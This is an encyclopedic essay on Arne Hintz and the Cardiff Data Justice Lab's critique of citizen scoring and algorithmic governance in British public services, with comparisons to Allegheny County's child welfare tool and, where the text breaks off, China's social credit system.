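# Arne Hintz's critique of algorithmic governance and citizen scoring

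## From surveillance research to citizen scoring, up to 2018

Arne Hintz is a media and communication scholar at Cardiff University who studies what governments and companies do with data about citizens. According to his Cardiff publication list, his early work dealt with community radio, internet governance and the World Summit on the Information Society. In 2013 he co-edited a book on WikiLeaks, and surveillance then became one of his main subjects. With Lina Dencik and Joanna Redden, also of Cardiff, he founded the Data Justice Lab, a research group on the social consequences of data collection and automated decisions, which launched publicly in 2017. Biographical notes from 2019 list all three as co-directors. Hintz wrote most of his work on scoring with these colleagues, and the critique attributed to him is largely theirs too.

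Hintz criticises citizen scoring, the use of data analytics by governments to categorise, assess and predict the behaviour of individuals or populations. Credit scoring works in a similar way. A lender holds records of a customer's loans, card balances and missed payments. Turning social activity and behaviour into data that can be collected and analysed is called datafication. The lender then compares the customer with past borrowers to estimate how likely they are to default. This is predictive analytics, the use of statistical methods and past data to estimate what a person or group is likely to do or need. The lender uses the resulting score to help decide who gets a loan and at what price. Public bodies apply the same procedure to assess, for example, whether a benefit claim is fraudulent or a child is at risk. An important difference is that a customer turned down by one bank can try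 another, but people cannot choose a different police force.

Data justice means judging data systems by their role in social and economic inequality, not only by their privacy or accuracy. Even if a lender kept its files secure and calculated credit scores correctly, a critic taking this approach would still ask whether poor people end up paying more to borrow.

### Private companies and public power

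Hintz and his colleagues' work on citizen scoring grew out of their research on surveillance. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were collecting online communications in bulk, partly through companies such as Google and Facebook. Hintz examined the companies' role in *Outsourcing Surveillance—Privatising Policy* (2014). He argued that states had handed much of the job of enforcing rules on communication to private intermediaries (internet providers, social media platforms, payment services), and that these companies had gone on to write rules of their own.

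Hintz began with surveillance. Social media firms make their money by collecting and analysing data on what users do, so a government that wants information about its citizens can get it from data the firms already hold. In the second half of 2013, Google alone received requests for data on more than 18,000 users in the United States and more than 3,000 in Britain. Companies also made their own decisions about what content to restrict. Apple removed a legal app that mapped US drone strikes from its store. Amazon and PayPal cut off WikiLeaks in December 2010, during a major release, while members of the US political elite were pressing for action. Hintz's clearest case was copyright. Under the US Copyright Alert System of 2013, which bypassed both government and the courts, copyright owners identified people who had shared their material, and internet providers warned those customers or, as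 a last resort, cancelled their connections.

Hintz objected that a platform in this position follows its own terms of service and political leanings, whereas a public authority would have to follow the law. But the cases differ more than his word "privatisation" suggests. In Prism, the NSA programme that drew on internet companies' data, the state used the companies' systems but kept its power, while in the copyright scheme it gave that power up. Hintz also shows only that the WikiLeaks cut-off coincided with political pressure, not that the pressure caused it. His argument still supports a narrower point, that whenever a public body buys a scoring system, some choices that affect citizens' rights are built into a company's product, where the public has little means of examining them.

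### Acting before the protest

In 2015 Hintz, Dencik, Zoe Carey and Hina Pandya studied how a public body uses products of this kind by investigating how British officers used social media to police "domestic extremism and disorder". That category at first covered militant animal-rights campaigners and had grown to include other protest movements, but it still had no clear definition. *Managing 'Threats'* (Dencik, Hintz and colleagues, 2015) reported the whole project, and *Prediction, pre-emption and limits to dissent* (Dencik, Hintz and Carey, 2017) developed the argument.

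The study relies mainly on five interviews with senior officers, each about 90 minutes long, from August and September 2015. The interviewees included the head of open-source and social media work at the national counter-terrorism command and a former head of the national domestic extremism unit. They were the right people to ask, but there were only five of them. Some refused to be recorded, the police would not specify the software they used, and the researchers acknowledged that they depended largely on what officers chose to tell them. The researchers also held a workshop with police and campaign groups, and collected tweets about three London protests, which they analysed roughly as the police would.

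Officers said the domestic extremism unit had begun using social media regularly as a source only in 2012. The riots of August 2011 had exposed how little the police knew about social media, and revelations about undercover officers had made open posts look like a more legitimate way to gather intelligence. In the week or so before a demonstration, police now collected posts about it and filtered them with lists of keywords, including "threat words" such as "guns", "flares" and "knife". They estimated how many people would come and judged whether groups they already knew would attend. They also looked for "influencers", people with many followers and retweets, whom the interviewees did not always distinguish from organisers. Police made little use of software that gauges a crowd's mood. They also made little use of location data, because fewer than 2 per cent of tweets carried any.

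People still did much of the work. For the 2012 Olympics, the police gathered 31 million tweets, automated filters cut these to 15,000, and further analysis and assessment produced 2,500 intelligence reports. Officers also checked what they found on social media against their databases and other intelligence.

Police could act before a person had done anything. One officer gave the example of a man who announces online that he will set off flares at tomorrow's protest. If possessing the flares is a crime, police might arrest him at home before he leaves. If he has only promised to cause mayhem, they might visit him and suggest another course of action. Police had also visited organisers whom they did not suspect of planning any crime to ask how they could help the protest go off safely, an offer that could also be taken as a warning.

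Dencik and colleagues explained this with an idea from the philosopher Brian Massumi, who holds that since the attacks of 11 September 2001 governments have acted on threats that have not yet taken shape. Police cannot observe such threats, so they need a way to make them visible, and data analysis seems to offer one. But people do not always do what they announce online, and their posts mean different things to different readers, so most of the data is inconclusive. Officers whose job is to reduce uncertainty may read the remaining uncertainty as risk, treat possible threats as probable, and intervene. Both monitoring and intervention are then likely to expand.

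The software adds to the difficulty because much of it came from marketing, where firms want to know who sways customers and how people feel about a brand. Police who adopt the marketing category of "influencer" can end up treating popularity as a reason for attention. One officer saw this danger and said that police had to be careful with the term. The police also did not necessarily know how the tools reached their results, and one officer said the algorithm was "beyond us". Officers relied on professional judgement to correct the software's errors, but that judgement involves its own assumptions, for instance about anyone who has attended earlier protests. These assumptions can be hard to see because the data appears neutral.

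The researchers' own attempt at tweet analysis gives this some support. In a sample of 53,688 tweets about an anti-austerity march, the hashtag for the black bloc, a tactic that police associate with militants, appeared 44 times, while #greenbloc appeared 202 times. "Guns" and "bomb" were little use as threat words at a protest against an arms fair, because the protest was about weapons. One of the most prominent accounts in the anti-austerity sample belonged to someone with 35,800 followers who tweeted about all sorts of news and was probably not an organiser. Only 5 per cent of the tweets were sent before the day of the march, which left little to base predictions on. But Dencik and colleagues had only Twitter data and a university tool, and a police analyst with other intelligence might have made fewer mistakes.

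The study shows that British police used social media to help decide whom to approach or arrest before a protest. It does not show how often they did so, and it documents no case in which a bad prediction led them to the wrong person. The researchers inferred from the logic of the work that there was a danger of police treating the possible as probable. However, they also recorded that the police had tightened their own guidelines, which now required authorisation for repeated viewing of even an open profile.

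### Authoritarian practices in a democracy

The police had to write such guidelines themselves because the relevant law dated from 2000, before the big social media platforms existed. Parliament replaced much of that law with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Hintz and Milan (2018) used the Act as their main example of how a liberal democracy can behave in authoritarian ways.

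Hintz and his co-author Stefania Milan, of the University of Amsterdam, took their central concept from the political scientist Marlies Glasius, who looks for authoritarianism in particular practices as well as in whole regimes. She defines an authoritarian practice as one that sabotages accountability, typically through secrecy, and so deprives citizens of information or a voice, and an illiberal practice as one that infringes a person's autonomy and dignity. An elected government can engage in either. Hintz and Milan drew on 24 expert interviews and ten focus groups from a Cardiff project on Britain after Snowden, and on some of the interviews with activists and software developers from Milan's own project.

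The Act brought scattered powers together in one law and opened many secret practices to scrutiny, but it also legalised and extended them. A wide range of authorities could now request records of people's web browsing, and the state could lawfully hack into citizens' devices. Outsiders' comments on the draft, most of them critical, had very little effect. The security agencies, by contrast, had what one parliamentarian called a "hotline" to lawmakers, and the data retention period for companies followed a suggestion from the National Crime Agency. Hintz and Dencik (2016) had similarly argued that legal challenges and official reviews made some reform necessary, but that security agendas, media justification and a muted public reaction pushed it towards more surveillance.

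That muted reaction is also part of Hintz and Milan's argument. The focus group members felt uneasy about the collection of their data, knew little about it and saw hardly any way to challenge or avoid it. Dencik and Cable had earlier called this attitude "surveillance realism", in which people resign themselves to a system they never really accepted. Hintz and Milan argue that this resignation helps entrench the practice, because uninformed and discouraged citizens are poorly placed to hold the state to account.

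"Authoritarian" is probably not the right word here. Both houses of Parliament passed the Act, and one interviewee, a critic of surveillance, suggested that it might be the most transparent piece of legislation Britain had ever had. Hintz and Milan reply that accountability was only superficial, since the consultation changed so little. But privileged access for one lobby is a common fault in democratic lawmaking, and their test does not clearly distinguish ordinary bad policymaking from authoritarian practice. The charge of illiberal practice is stronger because it rests on what the Act permits the state to do to people. It also applies most easily to scoring, where a lawful system run by a democratic government may still give the people it scores no information and no say.

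### From privacy to justice

If most people felt resigned to surveillance, campaigners against it needed to ask why their case had not moved the public. After Snowden, they had relied mainly on programmers, who built and promoted encryption and anonymity tools, and on digital-rights groups, which lobbied and went to court over privacy and data protection. Dencik, Hintz and Cable, in *Towards data justice?* (2016), called these responses "techno-legal" and asked what they meant to activists with other causes. Between March and June 2015 they interviewed 11 such activists from organisations including Greenpeace, the Trades Union Congress, the Stop the War Coalition and the housing group ACORN, recruiting most of them through existing contacts.

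Snowden's disclosures surprised few of the activists, who already knew about surveillance, often because police had infiltrated their groups. Yet at the time of the interviews only Greenpeace had overhauled its communications as a direct result. Others said they lacked the skill or the time, and several felt that encryption conflicted with being an open, lawful, public movement with nothing to hide. The activists also depended on the platforms that collected the data. ACORN, for example, used a campaigning program that pulled in supporters' social media profiles. Most sympathised with the digital-rights groups but left the issue to them, and one anti-fracking activist said, "I don't think it's for us to campaign on surveillance."

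Dencik and colleagues thought that objecting to surveillance on privacy grounds had helped produce this division of labour, because encryption leaves protection to each user and legal reform leaves it to experts. They also thought this approach was politically harmful. Privacy campaigners tended to accept "targeted" surveillance as a benign alternative to mass surveillance, although its targets are typically minorities and political activists. Some looked to Silicon Valley companies for protection because they offered encryption, and paid less attention to what those companies did with data themselves.

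The deeper objection concerns the purpose of data analysis, much of which aims to find patterns and sort people into groups rather than uncover any one person's secrets. Suppose a council gives extra scrutiny to every benefit claimant from certain streets. Even if nobody reads a claimant's letters and all the data is accurate and lawfully held, the people on those streets are worse off than their neighbours. That harm is hard to describe as a breach of privacy. Dencik and colleagues therefore proposed the term "data justice" for what data-driven processes mean for "substantive social and economic justice claims". On this view, housing and labour campaigners have a stake in data systems even if no one is watching them, because these systems affect who gets what. The Cardiff researchers credited a US consumer group already called Data Justice, which started in 2015 with the aim of treating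 big data as a matter of economic inequality.

The interviews by Dencik and colleagues show activists who regarded surveillance as somebody else's subject, but give no evidence that talk of justice would change their minds. Campaigners could also take privacy claims to court, whereas no tribunal hears claims of data injustice. Litigation had led the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, to find some of GCHQ's activities unlawful, and had forced governments to admit to secret practices. Dencik and colleagues wanted to argue for data justice alongside privacy, but in 2016 they could offer little more than a list of questions about workers' rights, welfare, discrimination and poverty. Answering them would take evidence from particular public services, and there was not much of it. *Data scores as governance*, Cardiff University's outline of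 what became the 2018 study, began by acknowledging that little was known about how British central and local government used scores.

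## The 2018 study of scoring in British public services

Cardiff University published *Data Scores as Governance*, by Dencik, Hintz, Redden and Harry Warne of the Data Justice Lab, in December 2018. Neither central nor local government published a list of the data systems it used, so the researchers tried to compile one. They sent 423 freedom of information requests, of which 20 concerned particular systems and 403 were general enquiries to local authorities across the UK. They also examined six systems closely, interviewed 17 people who developed, managed or used them, and spoke to ten people from civil society, mostly from groups such as Liberty, Big Brother Watch and Disabled People Against the Cuts.

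The same four researchers then wrote a journal article, *The ‘golden view’* (Dencik, Redden and colleagues, 2019), which analysed the requests and interviews together with discussions at two workshops. The title comes from a manager at Camden council, who used the phrase for a complete, joined-up picture of each citizen.

### What councils disclosed

By the time of the article, 328 of the 423 requests had been answered. Dencik and colleagues counted 53 councils in the responses that used predictive analytics, and they added 14 police forces from separate research by Liberty.

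The figure of 53 is only a loose count of councils that score citizens. Bournemouth's entries include software for modelling roundabouts and timing traffic lights, and Birmingham's two entries are general tools for producing reports and charts. Dencik and colleagues warn that not all predictive analytics leads to citizen scoring. Only four of the 53 councils (Bristol, Hackney, Newham and Tower Hamlets) are listed with a named model for predicting which children are at risk. The largest group, 19 councils, used software to check benefit claims.

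The list also omits some systems. Manchester City Council is not on it, although its analysts used statistical models to predict when services would classify a child as in need. Thurrock is also missing, although it had tried the same child-protection software as Hackney. The count of 53 therefore shows that many councils had bought or built analytical software by 2018, but it is not a reliable measure of how many were scoring people.

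Few councils released documents. By the end of October 2018, Cardiff University had obtained some information from 96 of the 423 requests, counting even one-line replies that named a common program. In response to another 173, councils said they had no such system, though some officials may not have recognised the terms. Of the 85 general requests that succeeded, 12 produced reports or briefings, ten produced contracts, six produced training manuals and three produced impact assessments.

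Some councils said answering would take more than 18 hours of staff time, the limit beyond which the law lets them refuse. Others argued that disclosure would help fraudsters or damage a company's commercial interests. One council raised the commercial objection on the advice of its contractor.

### Risk Based Verification

The benefit-checking software that 19 councils named, Risk Based Verification, sorts claims by estimated risk of fraud or error and sets how closely staff check each one. The Department for Work and Pensions described the method in a November 2011 circular and left councils free to adopt it. Leeds was among the first to do so, according to medConfidential (2020), a medical privacy campaign group.

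When a tenant applies for Housing Benefit, the council's benefits system passes the details to the software, which estimates how likely the claim is to contain fraud or a mistake and returns a risk rating. The council has already decided which checks go with each rating, so a claimant with a high rating may have to produce more documents than a neighbour applying for the same benefit. An officer then examines the evidence and decides the claim.

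Three private companies that sold data systems or scores to public bodies dominated this market. Xantura specialised in data sharing and analytics for the public sector, and a contract with Medway Council suggests that its version cost around £45,000. Capita was a large outsourcing company that also ran much of the benefits software. Callcredit, a credit reference agency, added information from credit reference agencies to its ratings. The credit agency TransUnion bought Callcredit in 2018 for about £1 billion.

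Through freedom of information requests, the researchers found 19 users of the most common scoring system in local government. The true number was probably well above that, even if some contracts had lapsed, because Xantura claimed more than 40 councils as users of its system and Callcredit more than 70. Big Brother Watch estimates that one in three councils were users at one time.

It is hard to tell how well the ratings worked. Callcredit advertised that its system increased the fraud and error detected in high-risk claims, but closer checks will find more mistakes in almost any group of claims. To test the ratings, a council has to check some low-risk claims just as thoroughly and compare the results. Cardiff University reported no such comparison. An honest claimant rated high-risk does not lose the benefit because of the rating, but has more to prove and may wait longer.

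### Bristol's score

Bristol City Council built its own system. A data scientist there thought nobody would be able to explain a "black box" bought from somebody else. The work grew out of the Troubled Families programme, which the government launched in 2011 for families with problems such as unemployment, crime and poor school attendance. Staff first created a data warehouse, a database that joins records about the same people from several public services. It held information on about 54,000 families and was designed to include 35 datasets, on matters such as school attendance, criminal records, unemployment, domestic abuse and mental health. The council was not yet collecting two of the datasets.

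The council then used the warehouse to model child sexual exploitation. Analysts identified what the records of confirmed victims from the previous two or three years had in common. The model compared every young person in the database with these victims and scored their similarity from 0 to 100. Staff saw each score with a short paragraph of reasons.

A manager told the researchers that the score did not predict that a child would be exploited, only that the child had the same characteristics as someone who had been. This distinction makes little difference, because the council used the scores to offer help early, which makes sense only if resemblance to past victims is some guide to what will happen. The comparison group consisted of victims whom services had already identified, so if services tended to overlook certain kinds of victim, the model would probably miss them too.

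The model counted only factors that raise risk, such as missed school and domestic abuse. It left out protective ones, such as a close extended family or a youth club the child attended every week. The council expected caseworkers to supply that information and decide what to do. If a flagged child already had a case coordinator, the system's staff asked what the coordinator was doing to protect the child. If the child had no support, the staff encouraged someone to approach the family. The council said it had used the highest scores to allocate 243 cases to key workers over the previous year.

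One of the council's data scientists worried about a feedback loop. If a worker sees a high score and alerts the police, officers may visit the family. The visit enters the records, and police contact is one of the factors that raise the score. The next worker then sees a higher score, even though the child has done nothing and nothing else has happened to them. To discourage overreaction, the team avoided traffic-light colours and the label "high risk". That may have helped, but police contact still counted towards the score. The researchers reported the loop as a risk that staff had identified, and gave no example of it happening.

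The council tested the model every week on two measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged children who belong to the group the model is meant to identify. Recall is the share of that group that the model flags. The model is of limited use if either is low, and a good figure for one can hide a bad figure for the other.

Precision figures came out later, in July 2021, when *How a police and council database is predicting if your child is at risk*, by Jake Hurfurt, head of research at Big Brother Watch, reported what the council had told the group. The exploitation model was flagging about 450 children, with a precision of around 80 per cent. From those figures, Hurfurt estimated that about 360 flags were right and 90 were wrong.

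The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the 80 per cent applied to those 450 children. In 2018 the council tested the model by comparing the children flagged with a target group of known cases. If it still did so in 2021, the flags it counted as wrong could include children whose abuse nobody had yet discovered. Ninety is a reasonable estimate of the number of flags that the council's records did not support, but the number of children in no danger may have been lower.

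Hurfurt gave no figure for recall, which cannot be calculated from precision alone. If 600 children in Bristol belonged to the target group, the 360 correct flags would mean that the model found 60 per cent of them and missed 240. If 1,200 did, it would have found only 30 per cent and missed 840. The council could find more of them by also flagging children with lower scores, but it would usually flag more children wrongly too.

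It would also need more staff. A data scientist had asked the council's internal ethics board how to choose when a list contained 100 people and there was time to work with only ten. So far, the council had sought to make sure that it could justify each choice. It had not assessed whether early intervention worked, or how the scores affected frontline staff's decisions.

### Alerts, rankings and matches

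Hackney worked with Xantura and the accountancy firm EY on a system to identify children at risk of abuse or neglect. It linked school, housing, debt, police and social care records using pseudonyms, so that analysts could not see whose records they were. Certain events triggered the risk model. A half-day exclusion from school would not, but a series of worsening exclusions combined with recent offending might. If the result passed a threshold, the system revealed the family's identity to a professional and produced a written report on the reasons for concern.

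London Councils and EY stated that over 80 per cent of the households the model identified as most at risk were at risk. This figure again measures precision, and it implies that up to one in five of those households were not at risk. It does not show how many endangered children the model missed. Hackney did not tell families that it was using their data or let them opt out. It also refused another researcher's request for the operating manuals, saying that disclosure would harm Xantura's commercial interests.

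Avon and Somerset Police scored people on a far larger scale. Using software from Qlik, the force gave each of about 250,000 offenders a percentage likelihood of reoffending. It combined this with a rating of the harm they might do, so a history of serious violence or a recent change in behaviour moved a person up the list. The force used a similar score to estimate who was likely to become a victim. Officers used the rankings to help decide whom to manage closely and, in cases of domestic abuse, whom to approach before another offence.

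Police interviewees said the model could score people too high or too low. A person could score highly because of a link to a murder even though detectives had eliminated them from the inquiry. The model also did not use intelligence reports, so it missed events such as the breakdown of a relationship, which officers knew could lead someone to reoffend.

Camden's Resident Index used IBM software to compare records from 16 council systems and score how likely it was that two records belonged to the same person. Staff could then see everyone with a record at an address, which helped them find illegal subletting and parents who had used a false address to apply for a school place. Camden estimated that it had saved £800,000 from subletting cases alone. The index also meant that some disabled residents did not have to reapply for travel passes and parking badges. It did not predict behaviour,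 but errors could still matter because the software might merge two people's records or fail to connect records that belonged to the same person.

Kent shows that a council can link a lot of data without scoring individuals for frontline staff. Its dataset covered nearly two million residents and drew on 250 health and social care providers. It contained encrypted NHS numbers, ages instead of dates of birth, and areas of about 1,500 people instead of postcodes. Public health analysts used it to plan services and to test whether they worked. In one early evaluation, they found no significant effect on health from the fire service's home safety visits. Patients could opt out through their doctor, and 2.3 per cent had done so by January 2018. Any member of the board that governed the data could stop an analysis.

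Kent bought commercial profiles, including Mosaic, from the credit agency Experian. Mosaic sorts the British population into 15 groups and 66 types according to where people live and the data Experian holds about them. Public bodies use it to identify people's needs, as well as companies looking for customers. The London Fire Brigade combined it with records of past fires to identify some 630,000 of about 3.5 million homes as being in priority areas. More controversially, Durham police used Mosaic in a tool for assessing the risk posed by defendants. Nobody outside Experian could fully check the categories, because the company treated its sources and methods as proprietary.

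### Who can see a score, and what it decides

Dencik and colleagues found no way, in any of their six case studies, for people to learn their score, see how the system had produced it or question it. This is the study's firmest finding about citizens' rights, and it applied to Bristol's in-house model as much as to commercial software. Bristol's staff could explain the model to a researcher, but a child's parents had no way of knowing that a score existed.

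European data protection law, which had just changed in May 2018, offered limited help. It gave people a right not to be subject to entirely automated decisions, but the law professor Lilian Edwards pointed out at the workshop where the researchers presented their findings that entirely automated systems rarely exist in practice. Managers and developers emphasised that a professional always made the final decision, and this human involvement tended to put their systems outside the scope of the right.

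Cardiff University researchers found no decision that rested on a score alone, but they relied largely on what practitioners told them and did not observe them at work. Some of the interviews suggest that a score could still strongly influence a decision. A police inspector said that an officer who concentrates on person B, although person A has the higher score, would have to defend that choice if A then killed someone. Following the score is therefore safer for the officer. In Risk Based Verification, which was not one of the six case studies, the rating alone determined how much proof the council would ask for.

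The study could not show what happened to people after they received a score, because the researchers did not follow any family, claimant or offender. In Hackney, the developers had no means of measuring the effect on service users either. Dencik and colleagues drew wider conclusions about power and inequality, but for harm to individuals they relied mainly on the concerns of civil society groups and on research from other countries. A welfare rights activist gave one second-hand account of a lasting effect, though it concerned a label rather than a score. The activist said that once officials had identified a family for the Troubled Families programme, a marker went on its benefits record and stayed there after the family had found work and solved its other problems.

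## The case against scoring and the comparison with China, 2018 to 2019

In 2019 Hintz and his colleagues turned their findings into a general case against citizen scoring. The "golden view" article, by Dencik and colleagues, based its case on British public services. Hintz, Dencik and Karin Wahl-Jorgensen, also of Cardiff, asked more broadly in their book *Digital Citizenship in a Datafied Society* what citizenship means once governments and companies constantly collect and process data about people. Hintz and his colleagues did not set out their reasoning step by step, but it contains separate arguments about power, opacity and inequality.

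### Power

Writers on digital citizenship had usually defined it by what people do online, such as campaigning or publishing. Hintz and his co-authors argued that whoever collects the data also helps to define the citizen, by sorting people into categories. *Digital Citizenship and Surveillance Society* (Hintz, Dencik and Wahl-Jorgensen, 2017) had already given the example of the NSA, which could lawfully monitor foreigners and so had to judge whether a message came from one. The agency weighed clues such as phone number, language and contacts abroad, and treated the sender as a foreigner if at least 51 per cent of the results pointed that way. An American with many friends overseas could lose a citizen's protection without knowing it.

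Applied to public services, the argument runs as follows:

1. Public bodies that join up their records can see much more of each citizen than before.
2. Citizens cannot see what those bodies have concluded about them, and cannot answer back.
3. Spending cuts push councils to buy data systems, which leaves them reliant on suppliers.
4. The systems look for risk, so officials come to see citizens mainly as possible risks, with no part in shaping the services they use.
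5. Power therefore moves from citizens to the state and its suppliers.

The evidence is strongest on how much public bodies and citizens can each see. Councils had built data warehouses, and in none of the six case studies could people find out their own scores. The evidence that public bodies became dependent on suppliers is thinner. Central government had cut English councils' funding by up to 60 per cent since 2010, and a developer at Avon and Somerset Police called data systems "a strategic imperative" for any organisation facing cuts. This explains why public bodies wanted the systems, but it does not show dependence. On that point Dencik and colleagues cite a Canadian literature review about smart cities. Their own cases include Bristol, which built its own model, and Manchester, which bought and adapted an IBM product.

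The weakest step is the claim about how officials see people. Dencik and colleagues write that the golden view positions citizens "not as participants or co-creators, but primarily as (potential) risks". But an officer checking a benefit claim in 1995 probably did not think of the claimant as a co-creator either. To show that scoring caused this view, the researchers would need to compare it with how officials saw people beforehand, and they did not.

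The state also has a good reason to link records. Dencik and colleagues acknowledge that the push to do so came partly from cases in which agencies seemed to have failed to share and act on information before a child died. Two of the best known are those of Victoria Climbié, who died in 2000, and Peter Connelly ("Baby P"), who died in 2007. A school may think little of a child's absences, a doctor of bruises and the police of a fight, but someone with all three records would be alarmed.

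This is a stronger argument for sharing records than for scoring people. *Datafied child welfare services* (Redden, Dencik and Warne, 2020) describes how Manchester's database joined 16 datasets and let caseworkers look back five years, without making predictions about individual families. Manchester also asked people for consent. Hackney did not, because it thought asking would make its system less effective. That was a reasonable concern, since a parent who is harming a child has good reason to refuse. A score might still help when no caseworker is looking at the family yet, but it may not help if an agency already knows about a child and does nothing.

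### Opacity

Dencik and colleagues also describe several kinds of obscurity that can make one another worse. Suppliers keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. The rules on what councils must explain are unclear, and councils do not agree on what counts as data analytics. Staff may then defer to scores they cannot examine. If a model wrongly rates a family as high-risk, the social worker cannot find the mistake because the supplier will not reveal the method. Nobody requires the council to look for it, and the family cannot complain about a score it does not know exists.

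The secrecy and the lack of clear rules are well documented, but the evidence on whether staff defer to the technology is mixed. Dencik and colleagues point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. One police inspector complained that some people still said following the technology "is what we must do", and a Bristol developer admitted that the system might push staff into activity they would not otherwise undertake. Managers, however, complained that frontline staff distrusted the technology. Both could be true of different people in the same office, and the interviews cannot show which was more common. The difference matters because a score does much less harm if staff ignore it than if they obey it.

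Human judgement is hard to inspect too. A social worker with a groundless suspicion about a family may never write it down, and nobody can rerun the decision with the family's race changed. Erin Dalton, who runs human services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, defended her county's scoring tool on similar grounds. In NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, she says workers should not have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

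This reply works only if the public body lets outsiders examine the model. Allegheny County commissioned and published an independent evaluation, but few British councils released even an internal report. Opacity is therefore a strong objection to how British councils ran their systems, but a weaker one to scoring itself.

### Inequality

The argument about inequality starts from the fact that public bodies know most about people who use public services, who are disproportionately poor. If two parents have the same drinking problem and one pays for a private clinic while the other goes to a public one, only the second leaves a record that a council might use. A model trained on such records can rely on variables that stand in for poverty, such as how long someone has claimed benefits. Poor families then get higher scores than richer families whose children are in the same danger. An interviewee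 from the police-monitoring group Netpol said scoring is "something you only encounter when you are part of a risk group".

Dencik and colleagues add that a score treats the person or household as the cause of a problem. A model can include a child's absences from school but not cuts to the school's budget, or a parent's benefit claims but not the insecure job that made them necessary. Officials who rely on the model may try to change the family's behaviour and neglect causes outside the home.

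Dencik and colleagues relied on research from other countries, including Virginia Eubanks's work on the United States, as evidence of how scoring affects the poor. They did not test whether any British model gave poor families scores that were too high. A higher score may be correct, because poverty can itself put children at risk. A family may gain if the score brings a youth worker, but it loses if the score brings a demand for more paperwork before the rent is paid. The worry that scoring distracts from wider causes is reasonable, but social workers dealt with one household at a time long before they had scores, and the study found no council that had stopped looking at those causes because of its software.

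### Evidence from Allegheny County

Researchers have studied Allegheny County's score much more closely than any of the British ones. The county, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016 to help staff on its child maltreatment hotline decide which reports to investigate. Staff use it for reports of problems such as neglect, truancy or parental drug use, but not for allegations of physical or sexual abuse, which they must investigate anyway. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), developers trained the model on the county's own child protection and service records, the kind of data that critics say over-represents the poor.

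For each person connected with a report, the first version estimated the risk of another report and the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home. The screener saw a single number from 1 to 20, based on the highest of these risks. If the removal score was above 18, the default was to investigate, though staff could decide otherwise.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 reported afterwards. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if staff then took further action, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. By this measure, decisions to investigate became more accurate, but part of the gain faded, and faster for Black children. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate. The tool did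 not make screeners more consistent with one another, but the researchers could compare only 11 of them and might have missed a change.

A second report is weak evidence that the first deserved an investigation. The county later stopped predicting repeat reports because high scores "could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect", as its Department of Human Services explained in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The same doubt applies to the evaluation's measure of accuracy. Further action by investigators is better evidence because, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), they did not see the score, so it could not influence them directly.

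Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, then examined an updated tool. They compared children reported in the same early period with about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021. The chance that a report led to an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, mostly among children with the highest scores. After an investigation, the risk that a child would leave home within 180 days fell by 2.7 points.

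Not all of that fall can be due to the tool, because removals following allegations of abuse, for which screeners did not use it, also fell by 1.5 points. If those cases are a fair comparison, the tool and the policies that came with it could account for the remaining 1.2 points or so. The share of investigated cases that the county accepted for services dropped by 8 points, even though the average score of the investigated children had gone up. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes or COVID-19.

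They also found that racial differences generally narrowed but did not disappear. How staff use the score seems to matter a great deal. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, calculated that the tool on its own would have made more racially unequal decisions than the staff did. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined when Allegheny screeners overrode the tool, and did not find a racial pattern in the overrides that would have worsened existing disparities. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, tested more directly what happens when staff receive a score. Access to the algorithm narrowed the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children. It cut investigations of Black children as a whole by 13 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise.

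A score built from service records can be more unequal than the decisions of the staff who use it, as the Cardiff researchers would expect, but introducing one does not necessarily make the service more unequal. Race is not the same as poverty, however. The neglect that the Allegheny tool tries to identify includes inadequate housing, according to NCJA, and a family may live in bad housing because it cannot afford better.

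Allegheny also supports the argument about power better than most of the British interviews do. Someone had to decide that scores above 18 would lead to investigation by default, and that a repeat report counted as a danger. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research that found the developers' design decisions amounted to policy choices outside democratic oversight. Even if a county reduces removals, families may still have no say in those choices.

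### Concessions and gaps

Dencik and colleagues report no decision that rested on a score alone. They concede that harm may be unintentional and that councils were weighing privacy against vulnerable people's right to protection. They also say the benefits "remain unproven", because interviewees often could not name any concrete measure that had followed from the systems. That criticism is fair, but the harms in Britain were also unproven.

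The book does little to fill this gap. Dander (2020), in *Digital Citizenship zwischen Datafizierung und Performativität*, explains that the book's own research came from the Cardiff project on Britain after the Snowden leaks and included interviews with more than 40 people in journalism, politics, technology and activism. This research is useful evidence about surveillance. For instance, members of minorities in its discussion groups were especially likely to consider censoring themselves. But the findings may not apply to a council with too few social workers, which collects data for different reasons than an intelligence agency does.

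*Digital citizenship in a datafied society* also leaves it unclear what a just system would look like. In a favourable review of the same title, Gangneux (2019) says that the book could have expanded on what data justice involves and how to apply it. A council that cannot visit every worrying family still has to choose which ones to visit. If it should not rank families by score, it needs another method, which may also be biased. Redden and colleagues reasonably ask whether public bodies should use predictive systems in child welfare at all, but a council would also need a standard for answering that question.

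### The comparison with China

Hintz and his colleagues often mentioned China's social credit system, and their early description of it was wrong. In 2017 they wrote that China would introduce a "social media credit score" in 2020 that would use people's friends, messages and spending habits to determine what services they could have. Hintz called the Chinese score "the most comprehensive attempt at data governance to date" in *Digital citizenship in the scoring society*, a conference abstract presenting early results from the British study. He said other countries already had or were developing citizen scoring on a smaller scale.

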